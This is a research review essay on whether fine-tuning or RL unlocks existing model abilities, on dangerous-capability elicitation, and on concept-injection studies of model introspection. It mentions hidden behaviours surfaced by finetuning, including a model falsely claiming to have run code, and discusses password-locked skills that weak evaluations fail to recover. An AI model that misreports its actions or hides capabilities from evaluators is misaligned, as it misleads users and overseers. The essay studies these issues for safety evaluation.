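If a small amount of training produces a skill, that shows the training did not supply the parts of the skill, but not that the model had ever put them together. A short message can teach something new to a learner that already has the parts. For example, a chess program given the rule "Knights may also move like bishops" would play a game it had never played before.

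The number of parameters needed also depends on the training method and the model. Morris and colleagues got their result with reinforcement learning. When they trained the same 13 parameters to imitate written solutions, accuracy reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, it was 84%, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation makes a model absorb every word of a solution, relevant or not, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, though they note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger models needed fewer parameters than small ones.

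A large count is therefore weak evidence that a skill was missing. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides an example, although it looks at hidden tendencies rather than skills. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations. Training 5% of the parameters in a LoRA add-on brought this out almost as strongly as training all of them, but teaching the model to answer English questions in Greek took at least 25%. Gemma can presumably write Greek when asked, so the larger number seems to reflect how far the behaviour is from the model's habits, not whether the model is capable of it.

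Kane and colleagues compare every result with a control, which is either a similar model without the behaviour or the same model trained on an unrelated behaviour. When they trained 5% of the add-on's parameters in Qwen3.6-35B, the model falsely claimed to have run code at 64% of the level that full training produced. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger the false claims but none that trigger the other two behaviours. The differences disappeared when all the add-on's parameters were trained, and the model learned nothing when too few were. The method's false-alarm rate is still unknown.

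A bad starting prompt can also make training appear to unlock more than it does. Morris and colleagues give the untrained Qwen2.5-7B a score of 76% on GSM8K in one comparison and 88.2%, a figure taken from earlier work, in another. Training 13 parameters adds 15 points to the lower baseline but fewer than four to the higher one. The baselines probably differ because of the prompt or the method of extracting answers, in which case a better prompt would have recovered most of the 15-point gain without any training. The benefit of training is more convincing on harder tests. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 50.1%, while full training raised it to 55.2%.

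### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, so the same question arises on a much larger scale. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this training mostly makes existing ability more likely to appear. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, to compare models before and after training.

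The researchers were looking for changes like those in this invented example. Before training, a model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | Pass@1, average | Pass@128, average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.5% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does far better than the untrained one with one attempt, but far worse with 128. Yue and colleagues found milder versions of this crossover in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored about nine points higher than the trained one with 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

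Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since an untrained model gives more varied answers. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in the programming results, where lucky guesses hardly matter. Making the trained model's answers as varied as the untrained model's didn't remove the gap either.

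They also tested distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model stayed above its base model at every $k$, so pass@k can detect added ability, and the reinforcement learning they tested didn't add much. The reinforcement learning result differs from factual recall, where the curves with and without thinking stayed apart up to 100 samples.

Whether this means reinforcement learning creates nothing new depends on how rarely a model can succeed at a task and still count as able to do it. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 98%, the model completes the task two times in three. The training added no new steps, and enough samples from the untrained model would include a full solution, but anyone who needs the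 task done would say the model has learned to do it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts even random tokens would contain the answer. They reply that their untrained models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a fair answer for the problems they tested but not for tasks with many more steps.

Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters and leave open whether much longer training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that does extend the range of problems a model can solve. It uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the model's limit, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But the guidance adds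 outside information, much as distillation does, so this is compatible with what Yue and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning by itself can only reward solutions that the model produces, which is also why it failed to unlock mathematics in the password-locked models.

### What a failed prompt shows in an evaluation

Developers test models for dangerous skills before release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to bring out these skills. Developers can prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version not trained to refuse, or they can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Prompting is more convenient because they can use the same model for many tests.

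If a wide range of prompts fails, people who can only send prompts will probably have trouble too, though someone may still find a wording that the evaluators missed. The failure is much weaker evidence about what people who can fine-tune the model could do. Llama-3.3-70B scored 54 points higher after a little training than it did with five worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning censored models for honesty led to similar gains, even though the training included no examples of the censored facts.

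A failed attempt at fine-tuning is better evidence than failed prompting that a model lacks a skill, if the demonstrations were good. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for some dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Their experiments with Llama 7B suggest that training on a weaker model's demonstrations can leave a stronger model performing well below its ability. Evaluators can check their own procedure by locking a harmless skill of similar difficulty in a copy of the model and seeing whether the procedure recovers it. However, a deliberately locked skill may be easier to recover than one hidden by ordinary training. The check also becomes hardest to run where it matters most, because nobody can write the demonstrations once a model's skill exceeds that of the experts.

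## Reports about a model's own internal state

A model's reports about its own processing are hard to check. The training text is full of people describing their thoughts, and a model can imitate them without examining its own state. Researchers get around this by creating an internal state in the model themselves, so they know what a correct report would be.

### Adding a concept and asking about it

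They call the technique concept injection. To get the pattern for "bread", they record a model's hidden state at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for other words. They then add the result, $v$, to the hidden states $h$ at one layer while the model handles an unrelated text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. If it is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the model rambles about bread or writes nonsense.

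In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested whether the company's Claude models could detect concepts injected into their activations. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The yes-or-no answer is the more interesting one, because adding the pattern for bread naturally makes the word "bread" more likely but has no obvious connection with the word "yes".

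A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, answered yes before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Requiring the yes to come first excludes cases in which the model reads its own output, as when it put "amphitheaters" in an unrelated sentence and followed it with a comment that this was odd.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and injection strength. None of the nine released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Some versions trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms. The base models also gave many false alarms, and none of them detected injections better than chance.

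The explanation in the prompt mattered a lot. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only two of the 50 responses with an injection suggested that the model had detected the concept.

### A model that denies it by default

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and a stricter procedure.

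1. The model reads a first message and a fixed reply to it, while the researchers add a concept in layers 21 to 42 of its 64 layers.
2. They stop adding the concept.
3. A second message asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message.
4. The researchers begin the answer with "The answer is" and read off the probability of "yes".

The conversation contains the same words with and without an injection. The only trace of the concept is in the stored results of processing the first message, which later tokens draw on.

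In one version of the prompt, the researchers added a document explaining how later tokens can use earlier internal states. It also told the model that it was wrong to think it couldn't introspect, and it included the abstract of Lindsey's study. These are the average probabilities of "yes" over nine concepts:

| Probability of "yes" (%) | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Injection described, no document | 0.2 | 0.3 |
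| With the explanatory document | 0.8 | 39.9 |

A model that almost always denies an injection will often report one if the prompt explains how it could detect one, though it is still more likely to answer "no".

The middle and late layers contain a much clearer signal of an injection than the model's answer does. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens and found that runs with and without an injection begin to differ around layer 48. The difference peaks between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" approaches 100% after an injection. The last two or three layers then sharply weaken the signal. The same pattern appeared across the different prompts.

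Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found the same effect in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even when these models denied that a concept had been injected, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than it was without an injection. Injecting a concept lowered that ratio on unrelated questions whose answer is no.

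### Does the document only make the model agree?

A document with emphatic claims that models can introspect might only lower the model's threshold for answering yes, without improving its access to its own state.

The figures above allow a rough test of whether the document only moved the threshold for answering "yes". Moving the threshold adds a constant to every margin, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by the same factor with or without an injection. Without an injection, the document raised "yes" from 0.2% to 0.8%, a factor of about four. With an injection, the same factor would have raised it from 0.3% to about 1.2%, but it rose to 39.9%. The document must therefore have increased the injection's effect on this model's answer.

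Another of the documents, a poetic text about attention and salience, produced mere agreement. It raised "yes" answers to 47% with no concept injected, and injecting one lowered that figure.

The explanatory document did not work the same way in other models. The table shows balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | No document | Explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
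| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2 | 37.9 |

For Llama the objection is right. The document raised the false alarm rate to 97%. An accuracy of 37.9% then means the model answered yes on about 73% of trials with an injection, less often than on trials without one. Without the false alarm rate for comparison, 73% would have looked like a respectable detection rate.

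The document helped Qwen2.5-72B, but its content hardly mattered. Every document tested, including meaningless Latin filler, brought accuracy to between 79% and 94%.

In the 32B model, the filler did little when the prompt described the injection correctly, so the document's content mattered there. But the document doesn't seem to work as a set of instructions. When the prompt falsely said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights, the same document raised accuracy to 84%, higher than with the true description. The document may mostly counteract a trained habit of denying inner states. Testing the reassurance and the technical explanation separately would help settle this.

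Giving a model more help in the prompt can also make its reports less accurate. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried seven prompts on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. One, which described an injection as a strong association or something on the tip of the tongue, produced more false alarms and fewer detections than the standard prompt in both models.

### Naming the right concept

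A bias toward answering yes wouldn't help a model identify which concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore listed the nine concepts in random order, along with "no injection", and asked for a number. They had stopped injecting the concept by then, so a remaining bias toward the word "bread" could not produce the right digit.

They measured how much information, in bits, the model's choice gives about the injected concept. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. The 32B model's choices gave 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. With the document, the model's probability of choosing the right concept averaged about 30% across the nine, compared with 11% for guessing.

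Most of that comes from two concepts. The model chose "programming" almost every time it was the right answer, and "truth" 96% of the time, but these were also the wrong answers it gave most often. It almost never identified "bread" or "cats".

The researchers also read these choices from layer 62, because the signal drops before the final answer. The results show that information about the concept survives in the hidden states and that the document makes it easier to read. They don't show that the model uses this information when it says yes. In fact, identification was best (1.66 bits) under a poetic prompt for which the yes-or-no answers were at chance.

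Other evidence also suggests that detecting an injection and naming the injected concept are separate abilities. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, but never named the right concept in more than 14%. When it named a wrong one, the guess was "apple" three times out of four. Stopping the injection before the model began to answer barely changed how often it reported one, but at later layers, stopping early made the model much less likely to mention the concept. Many of the correct names in experiments like Lindsey's may therefore come from the injected pattern making the word more likely while the model writes.

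### Saying yes to other odd questions

If an injection makes a model agree with anything, a "yes" doesn't show that the model detected the injection. During injections, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no" and found no more "yes" answers than usual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts of less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post about 14 open models, explains that this control is weak because a shift in the logits can be invisible in the probabilities when "yes" starts out extremely unlikely. For example, the explanatory document's effect, from 0.8% to 39.9%, multiplies the odds by about 80. The same change in odds on a question where "yes" has a one-in-a-million chance would leave its probability below 0.01%.

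The post compared logits instead. On average across the 14 models, injections moved answers to "Did you detect an injected thought?" towards "yes" no more than they moved answers to questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" Individual models differed widely in both directions. Injections also tended to move confident "yes" answers towards "no", so the post's explanation is that they pull every margin between the "yes" and "no" logits towards zero.

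That can't be the whole explanation, because a margin that only moves towards zero never crosses it, so the probability of "yes" could never rise from below 50% to above it. Qwen2.5-72B reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, which requires the probability of "yes" to be at least 77% with an injection and at most 23% without one. The post also covers seven depths and five strengths, and averaging could hide an effect that appears at only a few depths or strengths.

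Harder control questions give a more mixed picture. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked some that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some documents, though not the explanatory document, injections moved these answers more than answers about injection. Lederman and Mahowald kept the format of the original prompt but asked about things that couldn't be true. At one of the best settings for detection, Qwen3-235B answered in 29% of trials that it could feel hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It reported injections in its own states more often, but a good share of those reports could come from the same tendency to affirm strange claims.

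They also showed the model a transcript and asked whether *another* model had received an injection. The model had no evidence either way, yet at many layers it answered yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. The rate of yes answers was clearly higher for questions about itself only at some of the earlier layers.

### An injection, or just something unusual

A model might also detect that something is wrong without detecting that anyone has changed its hidden states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which they changed only the text. In these trials, the prompt repeatedly told the model that it was obsessed with a subject such as sushi.

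When the only choices were "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these texts as injections. The researchers then added a third choice, manipulation of the prompt. With one wording, Llama answered as follows:

| What had happened | "Nothing" (%) | "Injection" (%) | "Prompt manipulation" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Injection | 22 | 40 | 38 |
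| Prompt manipulation | 55 | 17 | 28 |

Llama clearly reacted to injections, since it answered "nothing" far less often after one. But its answers named the prompt as the source about as often as they named its hidden states. Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularities.

In the last row, Llama reported more than half the time that nothing had happened, even though the manipulation was plainly visible in the prompt. This makes the test less decisive, because the failure looks more like trouble with the task than a limit on introspection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add that text changes hidden states too, so a model could have access to a disturbance and still fail to identify its source.

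Singh and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-72B almost never detected an injection, though the same model reached 88.6% with the explanatory document. The two experiments injected concepts at different points in the conversation, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference, but the failure clearly doesn't show that the model can't detect injections.

### Where the default "no" comes from

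Macar and colleagues looked inside Gemma 3 27B for the cause of the denials. They found features in later layers that promote "no" by default, and many weaker features in earlier layers that suppress these "no" features when an injection disturbs the hidden states. Resetting the "no" features to their values from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

This explains how a pattern for bread can lead to "yes" without pointing towards that word. It fits a model that detects a disturbance but not its content. It also fits a further test, in which the researchers added the difference between two concepts and then the same difference in reverse. Both directions triggered detection in 23% of pairs made from concepts that Gemma detects fairly often, and in 3% of pairs made from concepts it usually misses. If a pattern simply pushed towards "yes", its reverse should push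 towards "no".

Instruction tuning seems to produce both the denials and the ability to tell trials with an injection from trials without one. The base version of Gemma answered yes in 42% of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose intermediate versions are public, detection appeared only after the stage that trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

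Gemma detected injected concepts more often when researchers changed its internals than it did under the standard prompt. Removing the direction associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%. False alarms also rose, from zero to 7.3%, so part of the gain may come from a lower threshold for reporting an injection. The researchers also used examples of correct reports to train a single vector to add at one layer. This raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. The training taught the model what a correct report looks like, but the vector is the same on every trial, so it can't provide information about whether an injection has occurred.

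None of these studies combined the explanatory document with the questions about another model or about impossible experiences. If the 32B model also said that another model had received an injection, or that it could feel its hands, much of the rise to 39.9% would come from a tendency to agree. The low false-alarm rate doesn't rule this out, because it was measured in trials where nothing had disturbed the hidden states.
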